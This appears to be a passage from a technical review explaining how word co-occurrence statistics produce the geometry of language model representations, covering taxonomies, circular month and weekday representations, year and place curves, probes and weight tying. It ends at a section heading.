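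They could not simply compare eigenvectors one by one. In the four-word example, the contrasts for bird against fish and flower against tree have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of them is an equally valid eigenvector. One such mixture is (1, −1, 1, −1), which sets bird and flower against fish and tree. Small fluctuations in the counts determine which mixture appears. Nava and Wyart therefore compared the spaces spanned by the k strongest patterns:

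g(k) = (1/k) Σ (uᵢ·vⱼ)²,

where u₁ to uₖ are the measured eigenvectors, v₁ to vₖ are the predicted ones, and the sum runs over all pairs. The value is 1 if the two spaces coincide and k/15 on average for random ones. Adding up g(k) − k/15 for k from 1 to 15 gives a single score per tree, which is 7 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one.

Both sets of vectors matched the prediction much better than a control that shuffled vectors among words across the whole vocabulary. This control is weak because the words in a tree are all related, so their vectors tend to be similar, and that similarity alone produces a first pattern with the same sign throughout. Nava and Wyart added a stricter control that keeps the same 15 vectors and shuffles only their positions in the tree. The original arrangement still matched better, so the vectors reflect the branching as well as the general topic.

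Gemma's vectors still beat both controls when they were centred but not whitened. The result also held when a power law replaced the exponential curve. Using seven-word trees raised the number of root words from 21 to 144, and the match exceeded the stricter control for most of the 144.

In these tests, thousands of trees under the same root reuse many of the same words, so the number of roots is a better guide to the amount of independent evidence than the number of trees. Requiring complete binary trees also favours parts of WordNet with many common single-token words.

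### Right angles from a fitted curve

Nava and Wyart also asked whether co-occurrence could produce the right angles that Park and colleagues derived from the requirements of steering. They computed a vector for every word in the taxonomy from the curve f(d), without a language model. They estimated category vectors with Park and colleagues' method and measured the cosine of the angle between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. The cosines were concentrated near zero, as in Gemma, but were more spread out.

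The four-word example shows where these right angles come from. We can use the average of "bird" and "fish", (0.59, 0.53, 0, 0), as the animal vector. Subtracting it from "bird" leaves (0, 0, 0.61, 0). This difference is exactly perpendicular to the animal vector because it contains only the contrast between bird and fish, while the animal vector contains only the two broader patterns.

If a category also includes its own name, the angle is no longer exactly 90 degrees. With the fitted curve, the angle between the average of "animal", "bird" and "fish" and the difference between "bird" and that average is about 92.5 degrees (a cosine of −0.04). "Animal" is one link from each of the other two words, while they are two links from each other. "Animal" therefore projects further onto the average than they do, and the projection of "bird" is slightly shorter than the average itself. Nava and Wyart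 also found that the right angles in their model were only approximate, even without noise.

The right angles also hold only for category averages, not for single words. If we use the vector for the word "animal" as the parent, its cosine with "bird" minus "animal" is −0.60 in the same model.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argued that nested word lists can produce near-right angles for arbitrary categories, so reproducing these angles is weak evidence for any particular cause. In the four-word example, the angle is 90 degrees for every q, even q = 0, where the words have nothing in common.

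Held-out words are a better test. In the fitted model, as in Gemma, held-out members of a category projected further onto its vector than random words did. Co-occurrence that decays with distance can therefore account for both the clustering and the angles.

However, the model for this test takes the taxonomy from WordNet and only two numbers, the height and decay rate of the curve, from Wikipedia. It shows that a tree-shaped pattern of co-occurrence would be enough, but not that actual counts are close enough to this pattern. The evidence for that is the match between the predicted patterns and the word2vec-like vectors. Nava and Wyart did not report the angles between category vectors estimated from the raw counts.

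### An earlier theory based on features

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) had already used the same mathematics to explain how a network could learn a taxonomy from descriptions of things. It studied networks that receive an item, such as a canary, and must predict its features, such as whether it can fly. These networks are linear, meaning they only multiply the input by matrices, and they have one hidden layer.

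One of their simulations used four items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) and seven features. All four items share one feature, each pair of siblings shares another, and each item has one of its own. Siblings therefore share two features and cousins share one. The table of shared-feature counts has the same eigenvectors as the four-word table above, with eigenvalues 7, 3, 1 and 1.

For larger trees, Saxe and colleagues generate features by a process resembling evolution. Each feature starts at the top of the tree as +1 or −1 and flips sign with a small probability ε along each branch. With many features, the average product of two siblings' values is (1 − 2ε)², and for two cousins it is (1 − 2ε)⁴. These are the q and q² of the four-word example, where q = 0.25 corresponds to ε = 0.25.

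As in Karkada and colleagues' simplified word2vec, the network learns stronger patterns first. A pattern takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε₀) to grow from a small strength ε₀ to strength s, where τ depends on the learning rate. With the settings of the four-item simulation, the network learns to separate animals from plants after about 2.2τ and canary from salmon after about 3.7τ. Between those times, it treats the two animals alike, so its estimate that a salmon can fly rises before falling. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

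A network without a hidden layer, trained on the same data, takes about τ ln(s/ε₀) instead, which is 10.8τ for the broad contrast and 10.2τ for the narrow one, so it does not learn the broad contrast first. The tree determines which patterns are strong, but the order of learning also depends on the network.

Saxe and colleagues also describe taxonomies in which some narrower contrasts are stronger than broader ones. Suppose siblings have mostly opposite features, with a similarity of −0.2, while cousins have a similarity of 0.1. The formulas for the four-word table then give 0.6 for animals against plants and 1.2 for bird against fish. In text, this could happen if writers who mention one sibling tended to avoid the other. Nava and Wyart's measurements suggest that this is not usual on Wikipedia, since words two links apart co-occurred, on average, more often than by chance.

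The theories differ mainly in where the taxonomy comes from. In Saxe and colleagues' networks, someone supplies the features that canaries and salmon share. Nava and Wyart need no list of features, because co-occurrence counts come directly from text. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* had already connected the two settings by training two recurrent networks and word2vec's skip-gram on more than five million words of speech to children. All three models learned complex semantic relationships among 720 test words, similar to those in networks trained on artificial descriptions.

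### Broad categories first in transformers

Nava and Wyart prove theorems about the final vectors of a simplified word2vec. Neither they nor Saxe and colleagues derive how a transformer learns, but experiments suggest that transformers also tend to learn broad categories first.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, trained very small transformers on an artificial language whose sentences contain words from four main categories in a fixed order. Some categories divide into halves and quarters that determine which words can follow which. In one model, the word vectors separated into the main categories by step 24,000, into halves by step 69,000 and into quarters by step 134,000. The predictions of 100 other models followed the same order on average.

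Early in training, one model ranked all 40 words of the correct main category above every other word, but did not separate the permitted quarter of those words from the other three quarters. It therefore gave high probability to sentences that never occurred in the training data. This error resembles the salmon that can fly, although the categories here have no meaning beyond the positions in which their words occur. The models had a single layer and vectors with only four entries.

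In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) found a related pattern in GPT-2 small, trained on ordinary web text. They compared the nouns the model predicts after verbs of giving, as in "sell to the", and after verbs of motion, as in "walk to the". The predictions began to differ between the two classes about 50 training steps before they began to differ between verbs of the same class. For a second pair of classes, both differences began to appear at the same time.

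Simple counting did not reproduce this order. When Jian and Manning estimated each verb's typical neighbours from a growing sample of text, verbs within a class first became less alike because of their individual differences. The classes became clearly distinct only later, with more data. A difference between classes can therefore be strong in the full counts without being the first to appear in a small sample. A plausible explanation is that GPT-2 uses the same weights for many verbs, so patterns the verbs share change its predictions first, whereas counting treats each verb separately.

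### Does co-occurrence replace a mechanism for hierarchy?

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The first half of their case is convincing. Ordinary word statistics can produce nearly perpendicular category vectors in a model's output layer, without a special mechanism for taxonomies or vectors designed for clean steering.

Co-occurrence explains how information about categories could reach the model, but it does not show that the categories play no part in the model's predictions. Words for birds occur together partly because people write about birds as a group, so the taxonomy is already in the text. A model that learns the taxonomy from co-occurrence may still use it to predict that the next word is probably another bird name.

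Tree distance alone may also not determine the similarities. *Network Features Based Co-hyponymy Detection* (2018) gives the example of "cat", which shares more contexts with "dog" than with "mammal". In a tree where "mammal" is the parent of both, "cat" is closer to "mammal" than to "dog", so Nava and Wyart's curve gives the opposite order. Sharing contexts is different from co-occurring, since words can share many contexts without occurring near each other, but vectors reflect both. A curve that depends only on distance also cannot distinguish a parent from a child or a sibling from a grandparent.

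The choice of words also makes the problem easier, because Nava and Wyart pair each word with a single sense and leave ambiguous words to future work. The counts still include every use of a word, so the position of a word like "bass" in the tree would reflect one sense while its counts would mix all of them. Their evidence about output layers comes from only one small model, Gemma-2B.

The most important limitation is that Gemma and the word2vec-like vectors were each compared with the same idealised tree, but not with each other. They could match the tree for different reasons. A stronger test would use words for which the counts and the taxonomy disagree. "Whale", for instance, might occur more often near words for fish than near words for other mammals. If Gemma's vector for "whale" were also closer to its vectors for fish, that would support co-occurrence as the explanation. If it were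 closer to the vectors for other mammals, pairwise counts would not be enough to explain the result, although Gemma could still have learned the correct category from longer passages, such as sentences explaining that whales are mammals.

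## Circles, maps and other shapes predicted from word statistics

If word statistics determine the geometry of language models, they should also predict which concepts do not lie along a single direction. The months are a good test because no straight line can put all twelve in order and also place December next to January. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the hidden layers of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the months in order around a circle, and the days of the week in order around another.

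They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. A circle meets this definition because, whatever the axes, knowing one coordinate of a point on it narrows the other to two values.

### Why the months form a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains the circle by a symmetry in M*, the normalised co-occurrence matrix. On Wikipedia, the entry for two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar, so January and February have about the same entry as June and July. Let C(m) be the entry for two months that are m months apart, going the shorter way round the year. If the months are listed in calendar order, each row of their part of the matrix is then the row above it shifted by one place,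 with the last entry moved to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant.

Number the months and give month i the value cos(30°·i). Multiplying the table by this pattern gives month i a sum over all twelve months, each weighted by its C(m). The months m steps later and m steps earlier have the same weight, and their values add up to

cos(30°(i + m)) + cos(30°(i − m)) = 2 cos(30°·i) cos(30°·m).

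Each such pair contributes a multiple of month i's own value, so the whole sum is a multiple of it too. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue

λ₁ = C(0) + 2[C(1) cos 30° + C(2) cos 60° + … + C(5) cos 150°] − C(6).

The pattern sin(30°·i) has the same eigenvalue. Together, the two patterns give month i the coordinates (cos(30°·i), sin(30°·i)), up to scale, so the months lie on a circle, each 30 degrees after the previous one. Replacing 30° with 60°, 90° and so on gives waves that repeat two, three or more times a year.

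Suppose that M* halves with each month of separation, counting both ways round the year. The eigenvalues are then:

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Number of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all months alike) | 3.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.95 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1 |

Subtracting the average vector removes the constant pattern, so the two strongest remaining coordinates form the circle. The next two coordinates form another circle, which the months go around twice a year, so January and July fall at the same point. Plotting the first three coordinates together shows the ring bent into the shape of a saddle.

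*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports similar values from 17 million words of Wikipedia, with eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59 for the yearly circle and 0.88 and 0.76 for the next circle. Exact symmetry would make the two values in each pair equal, so the symmetry is only approximate. The calculation excludes most uses of "may" as a verb, and excluding them raised the cosine between predicted and measured vectors from 0.90 to 0.96.

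"One month later" has no single direction on the circle. The step from January to February is perpendicular to the step from April to May and opposite to the step from July to August. Analogies by vector addition therefore fail. Even when we use all the coordinates in the example, adding February − January to July gives a vector with a larger dot product with June (0.53) than with August (0.49), the correct answer.

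### Years and places

Historical years do not wrap around. Karkada and colleagues prove that if co-occurrence falls exponentially with the number of years between two dates, the patterns are still sine waves but no longer complete a whole number of cycles. The two strongest coordinates form an open, horseshoe-shaped curve. Vectors for the years 1700 to 2020, computed from Wikipedia, closely follow the predicted curves, except for kinks at the two world wars, which an unusual number of articles discuss.

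Gemma 2 2B arranges the years in a similar curve. It also represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 with similar vectors, because its tokeniser splits years into digits. Co-occurrence between whole years does not predict this similarity.

For places, Karkada and colleagues assumed that the co-occurrence of two US states depends only on the distance between their centres. They computed the eigenvectors for the 48 contiguous states. The strongest patterns vary slowly across the country, so the coordinates form a distorted map. Word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B had similar patterns. This test is less strict than the one for months because the researchers chose the strength and decay of the co-occurrence by eye and left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

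The theory predicts the relative strengths of the waves better than their absolute strengths. Its simplest version assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but the matrix for Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

### Reading a date with a linear probe

Gurnee and Tegmark had shown that linear probes can read the year of an event, or the latitude and longitude of a place, from a language model's vectors. This does not require the years to lie along a straight line, because a probe can add up sine waves to approximate one. If many words are evenly spaced and the probe uses the R slowest waves, the share of the variance in position that it misses is

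1 − (6/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/R²).

The squared error is 39% for one wave, 11% for five and 6% for ten. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for a concept with D dimensions, a probe on the r strongest coordinates can reach a squared error that shrinks in proportion to r^(−1/D). Halving the error therefore takes twice as many coordinates for dates (D = 1) and four times as many for places on a map (D = 2). The proof covers concepts that wrap around and whose slowest waves are the strongest.

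The researchers tested the predicted rate on vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, which do not wrap around, by fitting probes to 60 randomly chosen years. As the researchers added coordinates, the error on those years fell at about that rate. The error on the other years peaked at 60 coordinates, just enough for the probe to fit the training years exactly.

### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

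Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months would disappear if they deleted the co-occurrences between months from the table of counts. They set M* to 0 for every pair of months, as if months occurred together only by chance, and left the rest of the table for 25,000 words unchanged. The months' vectors, with 1,000 entries each, still formed a circle in the correct order. The dot products between these vectors were even close to the deleted entries.

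The information survives in the months' co-occurrences with other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues explain this with a latent variable, the time of year, that affects how often each seasonal word appears. Suppose that "ski" is 1.8 times as frequent as usual in January and 0.2 times as frequent in July, following a cosine curve in between, and that other seasonal words have the same curve with different peaks. If the words occur independently of one another at any given time of year, two words with peaks Δ months apart occur together

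1 + 0.32 cos(30°·Δ)

times as often as chance predicts. The ratio is 1.32 for words with the same peak and 0.68 for words with opposite peaks. It depends only on Δ, so the hidden variable produces the symmetry that the theory had assumed.

The deletion has little effect because each month's position depends on all the seasonal words. A word's entry in an eigenvector is a weighted sum of all the words' entries, divided by the eigenvalue, where the weights are the word's entries in M*. If 100 seasonal words peak in each month, including the month's name, deleting the pairs of months removes only 1% of the sum for "January", so its coordinates shrink by about 1%. Karkada and colleagues prove that for vectors of fixed length, the effect disappears as the number of seasonal words grows.

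To test the explanation, they built a small table from the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again without the co-occurrences between months. The months still formed a circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order. With the 100 most seasonal words, the reconstruction was very accurate. Randomly chosen words also helped, but less. They had picked the 100 words by comparing them with the original month vectors, so the test shows that these words contain information about the order of the months, but not that someone could find the words without already knowing that order.

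Deleting a few word pairs therefore cannot refute the statistical account, which predicts that the circle will survive, just as analogies survive the removal of their direct pairs. A better test would make seasonal co-occurrence conflict with other evidence about the calendar. One could swap "March" and "October" wherever they occur near seasonal words, but leave sentences that state the order of the months unchanged. If seasonal co-occurrence determines the positions, the two months should trade places on the circle.

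In their published experiment, Karkada and colleagues changed only the table and did not retrain a transformer on altered text. They tried the deletion only for months, not for years or places. Removing whole sentences that mention two months would be a somewhat larger intervention, because it would also change how often the months occur near other words.

### Circles with and without correlated words

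Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders to compress lists recording which of 10,000 words occur in a passage of Wikipedia. With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed the same circle, and "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. In larger networks trained on the same text, the month vectors became almost perpendicular to one another and the circle faded. A regularity in the data may therefore have little effect on the geometry if a network has enough room to store each word separately.

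Prieto and colleagues also produced circles and maps without correlated inputs. They trained one network to add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock, and another to give the direction from one US city to another. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so no two numbers or cities occurred together more often than others. The first network still learned a circle, and the second learned a map. A probe fitted to some of the cities on this map explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of other cities.

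In these cases the task requires angles or coordinates, so a circle alone does not show that co-occurrence produced it. The data still determine the shape. The answer to a clock sum depends only on the total, so the table of questions and answers has a cyclic symmetry even though the inputs are uncorrelated.

### Distances along a curve

Karkada and colleagues derive the curves from text, while Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ask what distances along them mean. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the days of a year. They assume that the vectors change continuously with the value, and that the cosine similarity between the vectors for nearby values is a smooth, decreasing function of the squared distance between those values. Under these assumptions, they prove that length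 along the curve is proportional to the distance between the corresponding values, however much the curve bends.

In embeddings from an OpenAI model, distance along the curve correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. The fit for colours on the colour wheel was weaker. In GPT-2, twentieth-century years were in almost perfect order, but recent years were further apart. Measuring time by the logarithm of 2019 − year, where 2019 is GPT-2's release year, gave a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. Co-occurrence that depends only on the number of years between two dates cannot produce this stretching, so that symmetry probably does not hold for the text GPT-2 learned from.

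Modell and colleagues suggest that models bend these curves because linear operations can then compute more functions of the value. Karkada and colleagues derive the bends from the faster waves in the co-occurrence table. The curves also bend in vectors computed directly from counts, which no later layer uses, so the bends can appear without being useful.

The two theories also make different assumptions about nearby values. If similarity falls exponentially with the distance between values, as in Karkada and colleagues' model, the squared distance between the vectors of two nearby values grows in proportion to the gap between the values, not the square of that gap. Measuring the curve in ever finer steps then gives a length that grows without limit. Dropping the fast waves smooths the curve, which may be one reason Modell and colleagues had to reduce the text embeddings to a few dimensions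 before the distances matched.

### Does a model use the circle?

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and moved the point on the weekday circle from one day to another. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole vector. The models therefore read the starting day from the circle. GPT-2 also has circles, but it answered only 10 of 144 questions about months correctly, compared with 143 for Llama 3 8B. The circle can evidently form in a model that can't do calendar arithmetic.

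A model that can do arithmetic on months may not do it by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When the researchers copied the internal result of an ordinary sum such as 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model usually gave the corresponding month.

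The points on the curve between the words may also have no meaning. The co-occurrence theory predicts positions for seven weekdays, and researchers draw the curve through them. Engels and colleagues had suggested that the points in between represent times of day, after finding that "very early" and "very late" shift a weekday towards its neighbours. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving a weekday halfway to its neighbour changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours.

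### When word statistics give a single direction

A concept with two values, such as male and female, is the smallest cycle. Its table has only one contrast, (1, −1), so it gives a single concept direction. With three equally similar values, two contrasts have the same eigenvalue, and the values form an equilateral triangle. Twelve values in a cycle form a ring. The tree-shaped statistics that Nava and Wyart studied produce nested contrasts.

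Circles and straight directions can coexist. Karkada and colleagues prove that if the time of year and several two-valued attributes affect co-occurrence independently, the seasonal circle and the attribute directions lie in perpendicular subspaces. Text statistics produce a straight gender direction because gender mostly has two values in text and affects co-occurrence in much the same way for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman", but they do not make concepts linear in general.

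## Whether these accounts extend to hidden layers and to meaning in context

The circles of months and weekdays appear in a model's hidden layers, but the theory that predicts them gives each word one fixed vector. A transformer computes a new vector for each token at every layer, using the preceding text. "Bass" starts with the same vector in a sentence about fishing as in one about choirs, but the two vectors can differ a few layers later. Neither the softmax formula nor a table of word counts directly describes this computation.

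### Why the softmax argument stops at the last layer

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each block reads the vector, computes an update and adds it. If h₀ is the starting vector of the last token and u₁ to uₙ are the updates from the n blocks, then, apart from a final rescaling,

λ(x) = h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.

Whatever an early block adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later block cancels it. Adding a vector v to the stream halfway through the model therefore directly changes the logit of token y by v·γ(y), as it would at the final layer. It also changes the later blocks' inputs and thus their updates, and this indirect effect need not be linear in v. For tokens before the last one, the indirect effect is the only one, because their vectors affect the prediction only through attention.

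The log-odds of the next token are therefore linear in the context vector but not, in general, in the hidden vectors. The results on equivalent models do not carry over either. Two models with the same probabilities can have hidden vectors that no linear map connects, provided that their later blocks make up for the difference. For example, suppose that a hidden layer stores the royalty attribute r from the earlier four-word analogy and, instead of the gender attribute g, the product rg:

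| Word | r | g | Hidden vector (r, rg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | +1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
| queen | +1 | +1 | (1, 1) |
| man | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) |
| woman | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1) |

Queen − king is (0, 2) and woman − man is (0, −2), so the gender differences point in opposite directions. No linear probe can separate the female words from the male ones, because each gender occupies two opposite corners of a square. Yet the next block can recover gender exactly by computing |r + rg| − 1, and the final context vector can be the same as in a model that stores gender directly. So if hidden layers contain a single gender direction, the output layer alone cannot explain it.

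Researchers sometimes interpret a hidden vector by passing it directly through the output layer, a method called the logit lens. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, point out that the logit lens assumes the hidden layer uses the same coordinates as the final one, which is often false. They use the tuned lens instead, which fits a linear map and a constant for each layer and applies them before the output layer. Since the coordinates change from layer to layer, a right angle between two unembedding vectors is little evidence about angles halfway through the model.

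### One matrix for input and output

Weight tying, in which the input and output share one matrix, complicates the comparison between layers. Gemma ties its weights and Llama 3 does not, according to Lopardo and colleagues. However, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists the later Llama 3.2 models as tied, and PyTorch's *llama3_2_3b* function, which builds the 3-billion-parameter version, ties the weights by default. Qwen3 models tie their weights at sizes up to 4 billion parameters, but not at 8 billion or more.

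Lopardo and colleagues compared tied models with similar untied ones to find out which role shapes a shared matrix. They fitted the best linear map between two matrices and then measured the average cosine between each token's two vectors.

| Matrices compared | OLMo-1B, tied and untied | GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) and Pythia-2.8B (untied) |
|---|---|---|
| Untied output and tied | 0.719 | 0.637 |
| Untied input and tied | 0.525 | 0.507 |
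| Untied input and untied output | 0.574 | 0.518 |

The shared matrix resembles an output matrix more than an input matrix. During the first 1,000 training steps of a tied OLMo-1B, about 70% of the gradient on the shared matrix came from the output side. When Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input side's gradient by five, the matrix's cosine with the untied output matrix after 10,000 steps was 0.369 instead of 0.384, a small change in the expected direction. They trained each version only once, and the two public OLMo models used different editions of the training text.

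Tying doesn't affect the softmax theorems, since the output layer computes the same dot products either way, but it does affect explanations of why the vectors are where they are. If "owl" and "hawk" have similar vectors in Gemma, this may be because they follow similar contexts, or because the first block works better when similar words have similar inputs. Park and colleagues found the near-right angles of taxonomies in both Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, which is untied, so those angles do not require tying. Nava and Wyart's comparison of Gemma's vectors with the spectrum of a taxonomy has not yet been repeated on an untied model.

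### Factual relations and how often their terms co-occur

The best evidence that word counts matter inside a model concerns facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked why models represent some relations linearly and others not. For each relation they replaced everything the model computes between the subject's vector s, at a middle layer, and the final vector o, which predicts the object, with

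o ≈ Ws + b.

W describes how much each entry of o changes when an entry of s changes slightly, averaged over eight examples. This is Marconato and colleagues' relational linearity, but starting from a hidden layer. To test the map, the researchers use W to calculate a change to the vector for Miles Davis that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar". They make that change and let the model finish the sentence. The relation's causality score is the share of such edits that succeed.

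Merullo and colleagues measured this for about two dozen relations in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and two OLMo models (1 and 7 billion). For OLMo, they counted how often each subject appeared in the same sequence as its object across the 2 trillion tokens of training text. A relation's average count correlated with its causality score at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for the objects alone. Causality scores averaged above 0.9 for relations whose pairs had co-occurred at least about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models this held both early and late in training, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than the stage of training.

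A model can also recall facts correctly without such a map. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked. A star and its constellation had co-occurred only about 21 times on average.

These counts appear to conflict with the deletion experiments, in which removing the direct co-occurrences of word pairs hardly affected analogies or the circle of months. The results may depend on how many other words carry the same information. Hundreds of words near "king" indicate that a king is male, but few words other than "Boötes" indicate that the star Arcturus is in that constellation.

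The correlation does not establish that co-occurrence causes linearity, because relations with high co-occurrence counts, such as a country and its largest city, also involve famous subjects and standard phrasing. Testing this would require adding or removing training sentences and retraining the model, which Merullo and colleagues did not do. Their edits do show that the model uses the geometry, because changing the subject's vector along the predicted direction changes the answer.

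Linearity can also be used to estimate how often an object occurs in a model's training text. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on OLMo's causality scores and similar measures, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression on the model's probabilities and accuracy. Some errors were large, such as the estimate for Boötes, which was 346 times too high.

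### Word statistics inside Pythia

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tested directly whether hidden vectors contain word statistics. They fitted linear probes to Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters at 19 points in training. Some of the probes estimate how probable the current token is, given nothing, the previous token or the previous two. These quantities build on one another:

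log p(pie | cherry) = log p(pie) + PMI(pie, cherry).

If "pie" makes up one token in 10,000 overall but one in 10 after "cherry", the three terms are −2.3, −9.2 and 6.9. A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens and a trigram is a sequence of three. The trigram PMI measures what the token two places back adds to the information from the previous one. For the fully trained Pythia-1B, the best layer gave these results on sequences not used in the fitting:

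| Quantity | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Unigram log-probability | 0.89 |
| Bigram log-probability | 0.82 |
| Bigram PMI | 0.63 |
| Trigram log-probability | 0.76 |
| Trigram PMI | 0.18 |

The probes for bigram and trigram probability do well partly because they can rely on how common the token is, which the PMI terms exclude. Pythia's hidden vectors thus contain much linearly readable information about pairs of adjacent tokens but little about what a third token adds.

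The low trigram figure does not show that the model ignores longer contexts, because the targets come from raw counts in Wikipedia text, which are unreliable for rare sequences, and Pythia was trained on a different, much larger collection. The figure of 0.63 is not a direct test of the co-occurrence theory either. In word2vec, PMI is the dot product of two words' vectors, so neither vector alone contains it. A probe can find PMI in a single hidden vector only after the network has combined information from both tokens.

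Wang and colleagues then asked when the training loss depends on the directions that a probe uses. At each sampled position, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden vector, which is the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest. If a probe uses k of the d available dimensions, a random choice of k dimensions would capture k/d of the squared gradient on average. The Concept Energy is the number of doublings by which the probe's share exceeds k/d, minus the same number for a control probe trained on random labels.

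For example, the part-of-speech probe uses 15 of Pythia-1B's 2,048 dimensions, or 0.73%. If these dimensions captured 2.9% of the squared gradient, that would be about four times their share, an excess of two doublings. If the control probe's dimensions captured 1.46%, the Concept Energy would be 1.

Concept Energy peaked before the probe improved fastest for 11 of 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger one. But when Wang and colleagues used the point by which half of the total energy had accumulated, instead of the peak, it came before the probe's fastest improvement for only 4 of the 12 concepts in each model. About 45% of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, so the loss can act on the same directions again long after a probe can detect the concept.

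Hidden vectors can also keep information after the predictions stop reflecting it. Pythia-1B's predictions came closest to plain word frequencies at step 128 of 143,000 and then moved away, but the probe for word frequency kept working well. For subject–verb agreement, the predictions lagged behind the hidden vectors. In Pythia-410M, the probe for whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest around step 300, while the model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest around step 1,400.

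Simple statistics account for much of that probe's success. It reached 93% on sentences with misleading nouns between subject and verb, but a rule using only the last word before the verb reached 84.7%, and always guessing the more common form gave 66.9%. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden vectors, and they caution against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept.

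### Taxonomies in the hidden layers

Park and colleagues tested taxonomies only in the output layer. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues look for hierarchies in the hidden layers and allow names of any length. They use the same kind of map as Merullo and colleagues and fit a separate one for each level of a hierarchy. One map goes from Osaka to Japan, and another from Japan to Eastern Asia. Running the first map backwards from Japan gives a concept vector for "part of Japan". This vector should have a larger dot product with "Osaka" than the vectors for other countries do.

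They fitted the maps on some branches and tested them on others. For example, they fitted maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. They kept only facts that the model already predicted correctly. To test whether the model uses the vectors, they subtracted "part of France" from the hidden vectors for "Paris", added "part of Germany", and counted a success if Germany became more probable than France. The table gives the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. The rates in brackets are for a simpler method, which uses the average of the children's vectors.

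| Domain | Correct parent | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% (41%) | 67% (42%) |
| Research topics | 52% (29%) | 35% (5%) |
| People | 89% (47%) | 65% (10%) |
| Organisations | 93% (35%) | 57% (7%) |
| Organisms | 72% (44%) | 57% (18%) |

Averages worked as concept vectors at the output layer, but they work poorly for editing hidden layers. The larger Qwen3 14B was also hard to edit. On the examples that all four tested models knew, parent concepts were about as easy to read from Qwen3 14B as from the other models, but only 12% of its edits for organisms worked.

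The maps worked best when restricted to 150 to 250 dimensions. A map fitted on one domain could often still find the right parents in another, but edits based on it mostly failed. This is evidence against a single hierarchy direction that the model uses for places, people and animals. It also shows that the information that can be read from a model can be very different from the information that determines its answer.

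Sakata and colleagues nevertheless found that the sets of concept vectors from different domains had similar shapes. On a measure that compares clusters and holes in clouds of points, hierarchical domains were on average 1.88 from each other and 4.87 from ordinary nouns. Part of this gap may arise because the concept vectors, unlike the noun vectors, had been passed backwards through a fitted map.

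Word-pair statistics could plausibly produce the readable part of this structure. "Osaka" occurs near "Japan" far more often than near "Germany", and word2vec vectors can also be used to solve analogies about countries and cities. Sakata and colleagues did not compare the maps with vectors computed from counts. They also did not measure the angle between a parent vector and the difference between child and parent, so they did not test whether the right angles of the output layer also exist in hidden layers.

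### Steering "piano" from ugly to beautiful

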